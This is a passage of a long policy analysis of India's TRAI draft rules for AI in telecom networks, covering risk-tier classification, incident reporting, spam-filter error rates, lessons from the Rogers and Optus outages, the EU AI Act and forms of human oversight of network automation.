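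The officer could set a threshold when approving the tool. For instance, the operator might record an incident if the tool missed more than 150 failures in a month, or if any missed failure cut off a hospital or a whole town. TRAI would have to define the severity levels itself, because they determine which cases operators must report. TRAI would also prescribe the report format, according to Free Press Journal.

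TRAI may not need to invent that format. *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reports that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has released a standard for recording failures and harms caused by AI. Under the centre's proposal, a record would include the AI application, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. TRAI could add the supplier and the model version, so that if several operators reported trouble in the same week, it could quickly see whether they had all installed the same update.

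The separate database of harm reported by users would probably miss many failures of this tool. A customer with no signal cannot know that a model failed to predict the fault, and will just complain about the signal. The operator would have to compare the times and places of these complaints with its incident records to find the connection. A customer whose number a fraud filter has blocked is more likely to suspect an automated decision, so the database should work better for those cases.

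Both sets of records should go to the committee as they come in. If the predictor missed faults at three important sites in July, the committee could bring back routine inspections there in August, and the officer could reconsider the approval without waiting for the yearly review.

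## High, medium and low risk: how a system is classified

An operator with dozens of AI systems can't examine them all equally closely, and risk tiers are a way to decide which ones need the most attention. Under TRAI's draft, the operator's AI policy would class each system as high, medium or low risk. According to EconoTimes, the policy would weigh three criteria:

1. the system's significance to telecom networks and the provision of services
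2. financial and operational outcomes
3. potential effects on consumers

None of the press accounts defines "high", "medium" or "low". An operator might have to decide for itself how many customers must be at risk of losing service, and for how long, before a system counts as high risk. The list of criteria may also be open-ended, since Jagran introduces it with a Hindi phrase meaning "factors such as".

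The second criterion is the vaguest, because "financial outcomes" could mean the operator's money or its customers'. If a billing system overcharged two million customers by ₹20 each, the operator would initially gain ₹40 million, so a policy based only on the operator's losses would miss the problem. It would be sensible to count customers' losses as well as the operator's.

All three criteria concern how much harm a system could do and, as reported, leave out how likely that harm is, although engineers usually define risk by both. The omission is defensible because an operator classifies a new system before it has any record of failures, and a manager who wants a lower tier could easily produce an optimistic estimate. The validation tests can deal with likelihood separately.

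### Risk tiers and incident severity levels

Software that manages network traffic across a city would be a high-risk system from the day the operator approved it, and would still be one after running for years without a fault. If it slowed down video in one neighbourhood for ten minutes, the incident would probably be low-severity.

A low-risk system can also cause a serious incident. For example, a chatbot might give thousands of customers the wrong emergency number during a flood. The operator should grade this incident by the harm to those customers, not the chatbot's tier. Otherwise it could call the incident minor because the chatbot was classified as low-risk, and TRAI might never hear of it. The incident would also be a good reason to reconsider the tier, since whoever chose it had probably not thought about emergencies.

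### Which duties depend on the tier

The press accounts attach these duties to AI systems and incidents:

| Duty | Where it applies, as reported |
|---|---|
| Classification | Every system (Kumar) |
| Approval by the designated officer | Every system (EconoTimes) |
| Assessments before deployment or modification | No difference between tiers mentioned (EconoTimes) |
| Human oversight | All systems (Jagran) |
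| Yearly review by the committee | No difference between tiers mentioned (Kumar) |
| Recording and investigating incidents | All incidents (EconoTimes) |
| Reporting incidents to TRAI | Critical and high-severity incidents only (Free Press Journal) |

According to these press accounts, an operator could move a system from high to low risk without changing any of the operator's duties. Even the duty to report incidents to TRAI depends on the severity of the incident, not the system's tier. It would be odd for a regulator to require three tiers that have no effect, so the journalists may have left out a part of the draft that links duties to tiers.

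TRAI may also intend to let each operator decide how thoroughly staff must test and supervise the systems in each risk tier. The tiers are part of the operator's own policy, which could set these requirements. Free Press Journal writes that human supervision would have to be "appropriate", which would allow closer supervision of riskier systems.

In January, a month before its summit session, TRAI favoured self-regulation for low-risk uses, according to Vision IAS's *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report. The draft requires the operator's own officer to approve such uses, so it fits that description only if self-regulation can include compulsory internal approval.

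TRAI could make the tiers useful by setting minimum requirements for each one. For a low-risk chatbot, a one-page assessment and a day of testing might be enough. For high-risk traffic software, TRAI could require testing by someone outside the department that wants the software, a committee review every three months, and a rehearsal of running the network without it. Operators would save work on their simpler systems, but they would have a reason to classify a system's risk too low.

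### Combining the three criteria

A system can score high on one criterion and low on the others, so an operator needs a rule for combining the scores. The press accounts do not mention one.

An operator might use software to disconnect phone numbers suspected of fraud. Losing one number makes no difference to the network and costs the operator very little. But the customer may lose access to a bank account, because Indian banks commonly send one-time passwords by text message. The software therefore scores low on networks, low on finance and operations, and high on consumers.

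If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the two most obvious rules give different answers:

- **Take the highest score.** The highest of 1, 1 and 3 is 3, so the software is high risk.
- **Take the average.** The average is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. Rounded to the nearest whole number, that is 2, so the software is medium risk.

The tier that an average falls into also depends on where the operator draws the lines. If it divided the range from 1 to 3 into three equal parts, low risk would end at 1.67, which is the software's average, and someone would have to decide whether the software was low or medium risk.

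Giving more weight to the effect on consumers helps only if the extra weight is large. A system's average score must reach 2.5 to round up to high risk. For this software to be classified as high risk, the effect on consumers would have to count six times as much as each of the other criteria: (1 + 1 + 6 × 3) ÷ 8 = 2.5.

The choice of rule matters for many other systems too. Three criteria with three possible scores give 27 combinations:

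| Resulting tier | Highest score | Rounded average |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 4 |
| Medium | 7 | 19 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |

The table shows how strongly averaging pushes systems towards medium risk, although real systems will not be spread evenly over the 27 combinations. Under that rule, a system is high risk only if it has two high scores and at least a medium on the third.

Averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one, which makes little sense here. A customer who can't receive a password from their bank is no better off because the network is running well. The criteria also overlap, since a system that matters to the network will nearly always affect operations, so an average would tend to count the network twice and consumers once. Taking the highest score avoids both problems.

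That rule could put so many systems in the top tier that the tier stops being useful. If 45 of an operator's 60 systems were high risk, the committee would still have to work out which ones to look at first. The rule also treats a system with one high score like a system with three. An operator could use the highest score to set the tier and the total score to set the order of review within that tier. It should also reserve "high" for serious harm, such as the loss of all service, rather than ordinary inconvenience.

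### Five uses of AI

The scores below are illustrative, and both rules use the same ones. They assume a large mobile operator.

| Use | Network | Finance and operations | Consumers | Tier by highest score | Tier by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic management | High | High | High | High | High |
| Routine chatbot | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Switching off cells to save energy | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
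| Labelling spam | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Disconnecting numbers suspected of fraud | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |

The rules give different results only for spam labelling and disconnection. Both can harm customers even when the network runs perfectly, so an operator that averaged its scores would tend to underrate the risk of the systems its customers are most likely to complain about.

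Kumar suggests in *The New Indian Express* that traffic management could be high risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area. This is the newspaper's example, so TRAI may not have classified traffic management at all. It is a good example if the software acts by itself, but a program that only forecasts demand and leaves the decisions to engineers might be medium risk.

According to the same article, **a routine chatbot** may fall into "a lower-risk category", which could mean medium or low. Low seems right for a chatbot that explains tariffs and opening hours, provided customers with urgent problems can easily reach a person. If the chatbot can also make account changes, such as issuing a replacement SIM card, it should be high risk, even if most of its conversations are about opening hours. A criminal who persuaded it to issue a replacement SIM for someone else's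 number would start receiving that person's bank passwords.

**Switching off cells** saves electricity when few people are using the network. A cell is the area that one set of radio equipment serves on a particular frequency. Cells often overlap, and some provide basic coverage while others add capacity at busy times. Software that can switch off only the extra capacity is medium risk, because it might slow some connections if it misjudged demand. If it can also switch off the only cell covering a village, it should be high risk, because a mistake could prevent emergency calls. The operator could keep it in the medium tier with a fixed rule, outside the AI model, that blocks any command to switch off the last cell in an area.

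A system that labels spam calls warns customers but lets them decide whether to answer. A wrong label can make someone ignore a call from a hospital or hurt a small business that depends on phone sales. The harm to each person is usually limited, but the number of people affected may be very large, so a medium risk rating seems right.

Disconnecting phone numbers is high risk because each mistake cuts a customer off until the operator corrects it, and the customer may struggle to complain without a working phone. TRAI's chairman said in September that automated systems for classifying risk need "appropriate thresholds, safeguards and review mechanisms", The Pioneer reported.

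In all five cases, the tier depends more on what the software can do than on what kind of software it is. An operator should therefore classify each use separately. If one platform both answers questions and replaces SIM cards, a single average tier would understate the risk of replacing SIM cards.

The opposite mistake is to divide a system too finely. An operator could split its traffic management into one program that forecasts demand, another that proposes changes and a third that carries them out. It could then classify the first two as low risk because neither changes the network itself. But if the third program follows the proposals automatically, a bad forecast can still cut off a district. Programs that automatically act on each other's output should share the tier of the riskiest one.

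The reported criterion, significance to "telecom networks", also leaves unclear whether to judge a system against its operator's own network or India's networks as a whole. Traffic software at an internet provider with 4,000 customers is vital to that provider but hardly matters nationally. Judging it against the provider's own network would be safer for its customers, who may have no other connection. But this would also put the software in the same tier as a national operator's, so TRAI might need to adjust the duties for small firms.

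A list of examples from TRAI would resolve many of these cases, but the press accounts of the draft do not mention one.

### How often a spam filter is wrong

Spam detection deserves a closer look because operators already use AI for it on a large scale and small error rates can be misleading. Bharti Airtel's system, for example, marks suspected spam calls and messages on the customer's phone. Some operators have also started blocking spam before it reaches subscribers, according to Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules*.

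Imagine a network that carries one billion calls a day, of which 1% are spam. Its filter catches 90% of the spam and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate calls. These figures are invented and do not describe Airtel's system. The calculation goes as follows:

1. There are 10 million spam calls and 990 million legitimate ones.
2. The filter correctly flags 90% of the 10 million, which is 9 million calls.
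3. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990 million, which is 4.95 million calls.
4. It flags 13.95 million calls in total, and 4.95 million of those flags are wrong, or about 35%.

More than a third of the warnings are wrong, even though the filter makes a mistake on only one legitimate call in 200. Legitimate calls outnumber spam by 99 to 1, so even this low error rate produces a large number of false warnings relative to correct ones.

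An impact assessment should therefore report the share of flags that are wrong, along with the number of people affected. That share can change a great deal with the filter's settings and the amount of spam:

| Case | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 million | 4.95 million | 35% |
| Filter wrongly flags half as many legitimate calls (0.25%) | 9 million | 2.48 million | 22% |
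| Spam rises to 5% of calls | 45 million | 4.75 million | 10% |
| Spam falls to 0.2% of calls | 1.8 million | 4.99 million | 73% |
| Stricter filter: catches 70% of spam, wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate calls | 7 million | 0.5 million | 7% |

If spam fell to 0.2% because spammers gave up or moved to messaging apps, nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong, even though nobody had changed the filter. An operator that tested the filter in a month with a lot of spam could therefore get a misleadingly good result. The operator should recalculate these figures regularly using recent calls.

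The stricter filter is more cautious about flagging calls as spam, so it wrongly flags about a tenth as many but lets through 3 million spam calls a day instead of 1 million. Which setting is better depends on what happens to a flagged call.

### When a flag blocks the call

If a flag only adds a label, recipients can still answer the 4.95 million legitimate calls. If they ignore half, about 2.5 million legitimate calls go unanswered each day, although many of the callers can send a message or try again.

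If a flag blocks the call, all 4.95 million fail. The person being called may never know that anyone rang, and the caller may think the phone was off, so neither can correct the mistake and the operator may receive few complaints. The filter should therefore move from medium to high risk when it starts blocking calls, even if the model and its error rates stay the same.

The mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same callers. A spam filter that flags numbers making many short calls could also flag a courier company or a hospital confirming appointments. If each such organisation made 2,000 calls a day, the 4.95 million wrong flags would be enough to block every call from 2,475 of them. This would not show up in an average error rate of 0.5%, so the operator should also check how many legitimate callers have most of their calls flagged.

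Disconnecting the number is more severe than blocking a call, because one wrong decision stops all of that customer's later calls. An operator could therefore require more evidence for more severe actions. For example, it could label calls at the original setting and block them only at the stricter one. It might disconnect a number only after checking the customer's identity and reviewing complaints from several people.

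A system that did all of this should get the tier of its most harmful action. The tier should also be set as if nobody were checking the system's decisions. Otherwise an operator could classify a system as medium risk because employees review its decisions, and then cut the reviews because the system is only medium risk.

A useful filter can stay in service even if it is classified as high risk. In the original example, blocking also stops 9 million spam calls a day, some of them attempts at fraud, which people would otherwise have to deal with themselves. High risk should mean that the operator tests the filter more carefully and gives callers a quick way to get unblocked.

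TRAI's other rules affect this choice too. Board Stewardship reports that TRAI's 2026 draft amendments to the spam regulations include provisions on using AI to detect unwanted commercial calls and messages. A March note by Khaitan & Co (2026) discusses a TRAI direction on AI and machine learning in the same field. If TRAI judged operators mainly by how much spam they caught, they would have a reason to lower the threshold for flagging and accept more wrong flags. TRAI could avoid this by pairing any target for catching spam with a limit on wrongly blocked calls.

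#### Suspicions that come from the government

The warning that leads to a disconnection may also come from outside the operator. The Department of Telecommunications has a facial recognition tool called ASTR, which compares the photographs people gave when they registered SIM cards. If it finds the same face under several names, someone may have used false documents to get the connections. The tool may also have wrongly matched relatives who look alike, or a shop may have used one photograph for several customers.

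ASTR belongs to the department, and TRAI's draft covers operators, so an operator would probably not have to classify ASTR. But the customer loses service whether the suspicion came from the operator's software or the government's. TRAI could close this gap by having operators treat any automated process that disconnects customers as high risk, including one that works from a list from the department.

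## Whether operators' own classifications would be reliable

Under TRAI's draft, each operator would assign risk tiers to its own systems, and the press accounts mention no step at which TRAI would confirm them. If TRAI reserved regulatory oversight for high-risk uses, as Vision IAS reported its chairman wanted, operators' own classifications would determine which of their systems TRAI examined.

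### The case for self-classification

The best argument for self-classification is that operators know their own networks, including where there is no backup, while TRAI would have to ask. This is convincing for network software, but less so for a supplier's model whose inner workings the operator has never seen. Knowing the network also doesn't mean knowing how customers depend on it. An engineer may not realise that blocking a number also cuts someone off from their bank.

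AI systems also change quickly. If a chatbot gains the ability to replace SIM cards, it should become high risk the same day, and only the operator would know in time. This is a good reason to make operators responsible for keeping tiers up to date, but it doesn't mean their classifications should be final.

The third argument is that a regulator's list would soon be out of date, but that depends on what it lists. A list of products might last a year, whereas an entry such as "software that disconnects customers without a person's approval" would have made sense ten years ago and probably still will in ten years.

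Regulators can be slow. The EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026.

COAI (2022), the association of India's mobile operators, told TRAI that it was too early to legislate on AI and that doing so could stifle innovation. That argument is weaker now that operators use AI to flag spam and fraud on a large scale.

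### The case against

The main worry is that a high tier would cost the operator money. The draft, as reported, sets no extra duties for high-risk systems, but TRAI or an operator's own policy could add some. If these included, for example, outside testing and quarterly reviews costing ₹5 million a year, the manager whose budget paid for them would have a reason to see the system as medium risk. The draft's criteria are broad enough that the manager could justify either tier without lying.

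Broad criteria could also lead two operators to rate the same tool differently in the same circumstances, even if both were trying to get it right. Different ratings would be legitimate if the circumstances differed, since the same traffic software can do more harm on a network with no backup.

### What happens when people try to classify AI systems

The closest evidence comes from Europe. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 systems under the EU law while legislators were still negotiating it. The system descriptions came from a public library and covered ten business functions, from purchasing to customer service. appliedAI asked whether each system counted as AI, whether the law applied to it, whether it was prohibited and, if not, whether it was high risk.

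| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, between 18% and 58% of the systems were high risk. The European Commission had expected 5–15%.

Several of the doubts would also arise at a telecom operator. The draft law treated some "safety components" as high risk, but it was unclear whether these included software that predicts breakdowns, which is often not part of the machine it monitors. It was also unclear whether a system still counted as a safety component if a backup would take over when it failed. A tool that searches for security weaknesses could be high risk for one customer and low risk for another, even though it did the same job for both.

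These results probably overstate the difficulty a company would have with its own systems. appliedAI worked from short public descriptions, and a company could look up the missing details. EU officials also told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low risk. But in another German project from the same period, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), experts in law and computer science often could not tell whether a provision applied to a particular system.

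appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe, which is the opposite of what critics of self-classification fear. Both could be right, since heavy fines push ratings up and compliance costs push them down. appliedAI did not test its assumption.

For a more recent study, *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built a web tool that turned the final EU law into a series of questions. Seventy-eight employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it, and the researchers watched 11 of them classify systems from their own work. Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and only half said they felt confident using the tool without help.

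Of the other 67, who used the tool alone, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned a question that required knowledge of other EU product laws. In the observed sessions, people struggled most with systems that had many functions or were still in development. Some also rated a system by how someone might misuse it, when the question was about its intended purpose.

The researchers did not measure how many classifications were correct, so the 46 people who reported no difficulty may still have made mistakes. "Safety component", for example, has one meaning in the AI Act and another in the EU's rules on machinery. An engineer who knew only the second could confidently misclassify a system.

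An operator would not need to know twenty other laws to apply TRAI's criteria, but it would need to use more judgement than under the EU law. Someone who gets stuck on a definition in the EU law knows there is a problem. An operator rating "potential effects on consumers" can always pick a tier, so the uncertainty would show up only when someone compared its ratings with another operator's.

TRAI could test this cheaply before it settles the rules by sending the same 20 detailed descriptions of AI systems to several operators and comparing the tiers they chose. Two operators choosing among three tiers at random would agree about 33% of the time. If they agreed on 14 of the 20 (70%), that would be (70 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or about 55%, of the possible improvement over chance. This would be a poor result if the disagreements were between high and low, but tolerable if they were mostly between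 medium and low.

### When a low rating removes the checks

Two telecom failures show what can happen when a company underrates a risk. Both involved ratings of network changes rather than AI systems, but those ratings were also meant to determine how closely people would check the work.

The first was at Rogers, a Canadian operator, in July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and fixed-line service for about a day, and many could not reach emergency services. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, published an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

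Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases. In the sixth, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, the machines that direct traffic across the whole network. The routers could not process all the data and crashed within minutes.

Rogers had rated the first change in the series high risk and later ones medium. Its risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, so by the sixth phase the rating was low. Engineers therefore didn't have to test the change in a lab or get approval from more senior staff. According to Xona Partners, industry practice treats this kind of change as high risk however well the previous ones went.

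The algorithm's mistake is easy to make. Earlier successes can suggest that failure is less likely, but they do not reduce the harm a failure would cause. Five successes are also weak evidence about likelihood, because a procedure that fails one time in ten will succeed five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At Rogers, the earlier phases also involved different changes, so they were an even poorer guide to the sixth.

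The second failure was at the Australian operator Optus in September 2025, when a firewall upgrade went wrong. Over about 14 hours, 605 people tried to call the emergency number, and only 150 calls connected, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. RNZ (2025) reported that Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions and that Nokia had chosen the wrong method for the work.

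The change bypassed a deeper engineering review because Nokia had rated it both urgent and "no impact", according to the industry association TelSoc. Kerry Schott, who led the independent review, considered that combination of ratings unjustified. Three peer reviews missed the error.

As at Rogers, the earlier work had gone well. Optus and Nokia had completed 15 similar upgrades in the preceding months, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*. But a procedure that fails one time in 20 has a 46% chance of completing 15 upgrades without a failure.

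These cases show that an underrated risk is hard to catch because the low rating removes the checks that might have exposed it. They can't show how often operators underrate risks, because investigators looked at them only after something had gone wrong. Operators may rate thousands of other changes correctly. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone chose a low rating to save money.

The Optus case also weakens the argument that operators know their networks best, since a contractor assigned the rating. If a supplier proposes the tier for its own AI product, the operator should at least work out the tier itself before looking at the supplier's answer.

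Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm for rating the risk of changes. According to Xona Partners, it would have rated the 2022 change as high risk because it treats such changes as a "restricted" type, but the method was complex and had yet to be proven in use. The new method also lets laboratory testing lower a change's risk level. That may work for a single change, but it would be a bad way to set the tier of an AI system, because a system that moved to a lower tier after passing its tests might then get fewer tests after its next update.

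### How the EU AI Act divides the decision

The EU AI Act leaves companies less discretion because it lists high-risk uses itself. The list includes AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, and uses in areas such as employment and education. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need outside safety assessments.

But a company still has to decide whether its system is on the list. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it can also claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes this judgement itself and has to document it. Systems that profile people can't be exempted.

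The EU therefore still relies on self-classification, but it presumes that a listed system is high risk unless the provider can explain why it isn't. TRAI's draft, as reported, sets no presumption either way.

It is too early to know how well the European approach works. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the December 2027 date covers critical infrastructure.

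The European list would also need changes to suit TRAI. Software that disconnects numbers suspected of fraud has no obvious place on it, because the network still works when the software makes a mistake. The software might count as law enforcement if an operator blocked fraud on behalf of the authorities, but appliedAI found it unclear when a company with a legal duty to detect fraud was acting on the authorities' behalf.

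### Possible repairs

TRAI could keep self-classification but set a minimum tier for the most dangerous uses. A short mandatory list might make an AI system high risk if it can do any of the following without a person's approval:

- disconnect customers or block their calls
- change how the core network routes traffic
- switch off the only coverage in an area
- issue a replacement SIM card
- decide how emergency calls are handled

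Operators could add uses to the list but not remove them. They could apply in writing for an exemption, for example if a small provider's software could affect only a few customers. Rogers' "restricted" type works similarly, since it prevents a good record from offsetting the danger of a particular change. TRAI would have to update the list, but a use missing from it would still go through the operator's ordinary classification.

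Shared worked examples would help with the remaining systems. Schnitzer and colleagues found that users of the web tool opened definitions and examples more often than any other support. Only 9% clicked for an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available very highly. TRAI could publish 30 examples and offer a contact for the few cases the examples didn't settle.

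The European Commission's draft guidelines already include practical examples, and the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) covers 641 systems. The most useful examples would be close to the line between two tiers, such as a spam filter just before and just after it starts blocking calls. Operators would need less help with clear cases, such as a chatbot that gives out shop opening hours.

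A public register of systems and their tiers would let customers, researchers and rival operators spot inconsistencies. If three operators rated their fraud filters high-risk and a fourth rated its filter low-risk, the fourth would have to explain why. Operators could reasonably object that a detailed register would help criminals evade the filters, so the public version could give only the use, the tier and a short reason, while TRAI kept the technical details. Even a basic register takes some work. The European Commission has proposed that companies no longer have to register systems for which they claim the exemption, to reduce the burden on them.

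**Audits** would be the most direct check. After the Rogers outage, the CRTC asked the company how it had classified the change that preceded the outage and whether it was high risk (*Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)*). TRAI could ask operators the same questions before a failure occurs.

TRAI should look mainly at systems in the lower tiers, since any system rated too low would be there. Suppose an operator has rated 40 systems medium or low, and four of them should be high. If TRAI checked five of the 40 at random, it would have a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four. If it checked ten, the chance would be 70%. TRAI could do better by choosing systems that had drawn many complaints or had recently moved down a tier.

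Audits would also change the incentive to choose a low tier. If underrating a system saved ₹5 million and TRAI had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed ₹50 million for underrating to lose money on average. TRAI would need the power to impose such a penalty and the staff to do the audits. Many EU countries have been late in setting up authorities to enforce the AI Act, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*.

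Reclassifying systems after incidents would take little extra work because operators would already have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI. The system involved could move to the high tier automatically until the operator's committee had reviewed it. This would come too late for the customers affected by the first incident, and it could tempt operators to understate an incident's severity. TRAI could reduce that temptation by basing the rule on facts that are hard to dispute, such as the number of customers who lost service.

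Moving a system down a tier should be harder. The operator should have to show that the system can now do less harm, for example because engineers have removed its ability to disconnect customers. A year without incidents should not be enough on its own, since Rogers and Optus both had a run of successes before their failures.

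## What human oversight means in a telecom network

TRAI's draft would require human supervision of AI systems in every risk tier. Free Press Journal, which comes closest to giving the draft's wording, reports that operators would have to provide appropriate human supervision to minimise the risks of automated decisions. In Kumar's account, employees would have to monitor the systems and intervene when a system makes an incorrect decision.

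EconoTimes lists oversight alongside the pre-use assessments and doesn't tie it to a risk tier, which supports Jagran's report that the duty covers all systems. None of the press accounts specifies how much oversight is "appropriate", so the most sensible reading is that every system needs a minimum level and dangerous systems need more.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* take a similar view of safeguards in general. They say low-risk uses might need only basic commitments, such as transparency reports and a way to complain, while high-risk uses in sensitive sectors might need more.

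TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in January that human oversight was "indispensable" because automated decisions could affect millions of users, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*. That scale also makes oversight difficult, because nobody can review millions of decisions one at a time.

### Four forms of oversight

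"Human oversight" can mean several quite different jobs. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People can also set limits in advance on what a system may do, or review its decisions afterwards and correct the wrong ones. Each of these jobs makes different demands on the person:

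| Form | Information | Time | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The facts of the case and the system's reasons | As long as the decision can wait | Judging a single case | To refuse |
| Human on the loop | A live view of the system's actions, with alarms | From the first sign of trouble until the harm occurs | Recognising unusual behaviour and knowing what a shutdown would do | To stop the system at once |
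| Limits in advance | How the network behaves, including in rare conditions | Days or weeks | Predicting what could go wrong | To keep a limit that other departments dislike |
| Review after the fact | Records of the decision and the data behind it | Hours or days, while the harm may continue | Working out what happened | To reverse the decision and have the system changed |

A person who lacks any one of the four can't really oversee the system. For example, an engineer on the night shift may see that traffic software is misbehaving and know how to stop it, but need permission from a manager who is asleep. If the supplier controls the off switch, the manager can't stop it either.

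The label an operator chooses may also be misleading. Suppose software asks an employee to approve each disconnection but goes ahead if nobody answers within ten minutes. There is a human in the loop when the queue is short, but when a wave of fraud lengthens it to an hour, the software disconnects most customers without anyone's approval.

Kumar describes employees monitoring and intervening, which sounds most like a human on the loop. If the draft's wording is similar, an operator could meet the duty without anyone approving individual decisions, even for high-risk systems. The national committee went further and recommended human-in-the-loop mechanisms, where appropriate, at "critical decision points", so a person could review or override an output before it caused harm.

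It is less clear whether limits count as human oversight. A rule that software may never switch off the last cell in an area reflects a human decision, but nobody is watching when the rule takes effect. If engineers set the limit three years ago and haven't looked at it since, it is hard to call that supervision. Limits should count towards an operator's oversight duty only if someone also receives alarms, checks the records and revises the limits when the network changes.

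### Lahoti's two tests

The Pioneer reported that Lahoti asked in his September speech whether staff could quickly override an incorrect decision, and whether services could continue when an AI-dependent function became unavailable. These questions are more useful than a general call for oversight because an operator can test both.

The time an override takes includes much more than pressing a button. Imagine that software wrongly reduces the power of 200 masts:

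1. An alarm sounds after 2 minutes.
2. An engineer takes 10 minutes to find the cause.
3. Reaching a manager for permission takes 15 minutes.
4. Sending the command takes 1 minute.
5. The masts need 4 minutes to recover.

Customers have poor service for 32 minutes, but the override command takes only one of those minutes, so a faster control system would hardly help. Letting the engineer act without the manager would cut the total to 17 minutes.

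The continuity test covers what happens after someone switches the AI off, which depends on the system. If a spam filter is off, the operator can deliver calls without labels, which is annoying but safe. If a chatbot is off, customers have to wait for an employee. Traffic software needs a more careful fallback, such as fixed settings that engineers chose in advance. These settings might carry all the traffic at 3 a.m. but only 80% of it at 9 p.m., so an operator that rehearsed the fallback only at 3 a.m. would learn little about how it performs in the evening.

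The two tests are connected, because staff will hesitate to stop a system if they think the network can't run without it. The fallback also has to be independent of whatever caused the failure. Fixed settings don't help if the computer storing them relies on the same failed connection as the AI.

Staff skills are part of the fallback too. If engineers stopped balancing traffic by hand five years ago, the operator may still have the manual controls but nobody who can use them well.

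### How quickly the network decides

Whether a person can approve a decision depends first on how long the decision can wait. Many network functions work as control loops, in which equipment takes a measurement, software chooses a response, the network carries it out, and the equipment measures again.

The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers. In its design, the radio network has a near-real-time controller for control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and a non-real-time controller for longer ones. Loops shorter than 10 milliseconds run inside the base station, the equipment that communicates directly with phones. These divisions are a useful guide even for an operator whose equipment follows a different design.

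The fastest loops include scheduling, in which a base station decides which phones may send or receive data next. A common 5G configuration divides time into slots of half a millisecond, or 2,000 slots a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and about 500 slots pass in that time.

More staff wouldn't help. If someone spent 10 seconds approving the schedule for each slot, one second of operation in one cell would take 20,000 seconds to approve, or more than five and a half hours. By then the phones would have moved and the schedule would be useless.

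The O-RAN divisions suit machines better than people. "Non-real-time" covers both a loop of two seconds and one of two days, but a person can sensibly approve decisions only in the second. For human oversight, a finer division is more helpful:

| Time for a decision | Example | Oversight that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 milliseconds | Sharing radio capacity among phones | Limits in advance, and later review of overall results |
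| 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Moving phones between neighbouring cells | The same, with automatic rollback and alarms |
| 1 second to a few minutes | Balancing traffic across a group of masts | Limits and rollback, with a human on the loop for problems that last |
| Several minutes to hours | Switching off spare cells at night | A human on the loop, and approval of unusual changes |
| Days or longer | Installing a new model or changing its goals | A human in the loop |

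Some AI functions leave time for human approval. One example is intelligent network slicing, which TRAI reported that speakers described at its January event. Slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, for example to reserve capacity for ambulances. An engineer could spend a day reviewing a proposal for a new slice without putting anyone at risk.

People can also control a fast loop through a slower one. In the O-RAN design, the non-real-time controller sends policies to the near-real-time controller, which makes its own decisions within those policies. An engineer can't approve each transfer of a phone between cells, but can approve a rule that software must keep enough capacity free for emergency calls. One approval then governs millions of later decisions, which is efficient but makes an unsound rule dangerous.

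### What can replace prior approval

The national committee wrote that direct human oversight is ineffective in high-speed algorithmic trading, and suggested considering circuit breakers (mechanisms that halt a system automatically), automated checks or system-level constraints instead. The same reasoning applies to the faster radio loops.

An operator might use AI software to adjust the power of its masts every few seconds. It could let the software change a mast's power by at most 5% a minute, and never to less than half the approved setting. Simple code outside the AI model would enforce both limits. If more than 2% of calls dropped within a minute, the mast would automatically return to its last working settings, which engineers call a rollback. Two rollbacks in an hour would set off an alarm, and a third would put the mast on fixed settings until an engineer turned the AI back on.

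This arrangement could act within a minute at any time of day, and no engineer could watch thousands of masts that closely. But it has at least three weaknesses.

A mast that has failed completely drops no calls, because nobody can connect to it, so the rollback rule would not detect the failure. The operator needs a second trigger, such as an unusual fall in the number of phones using the mast.

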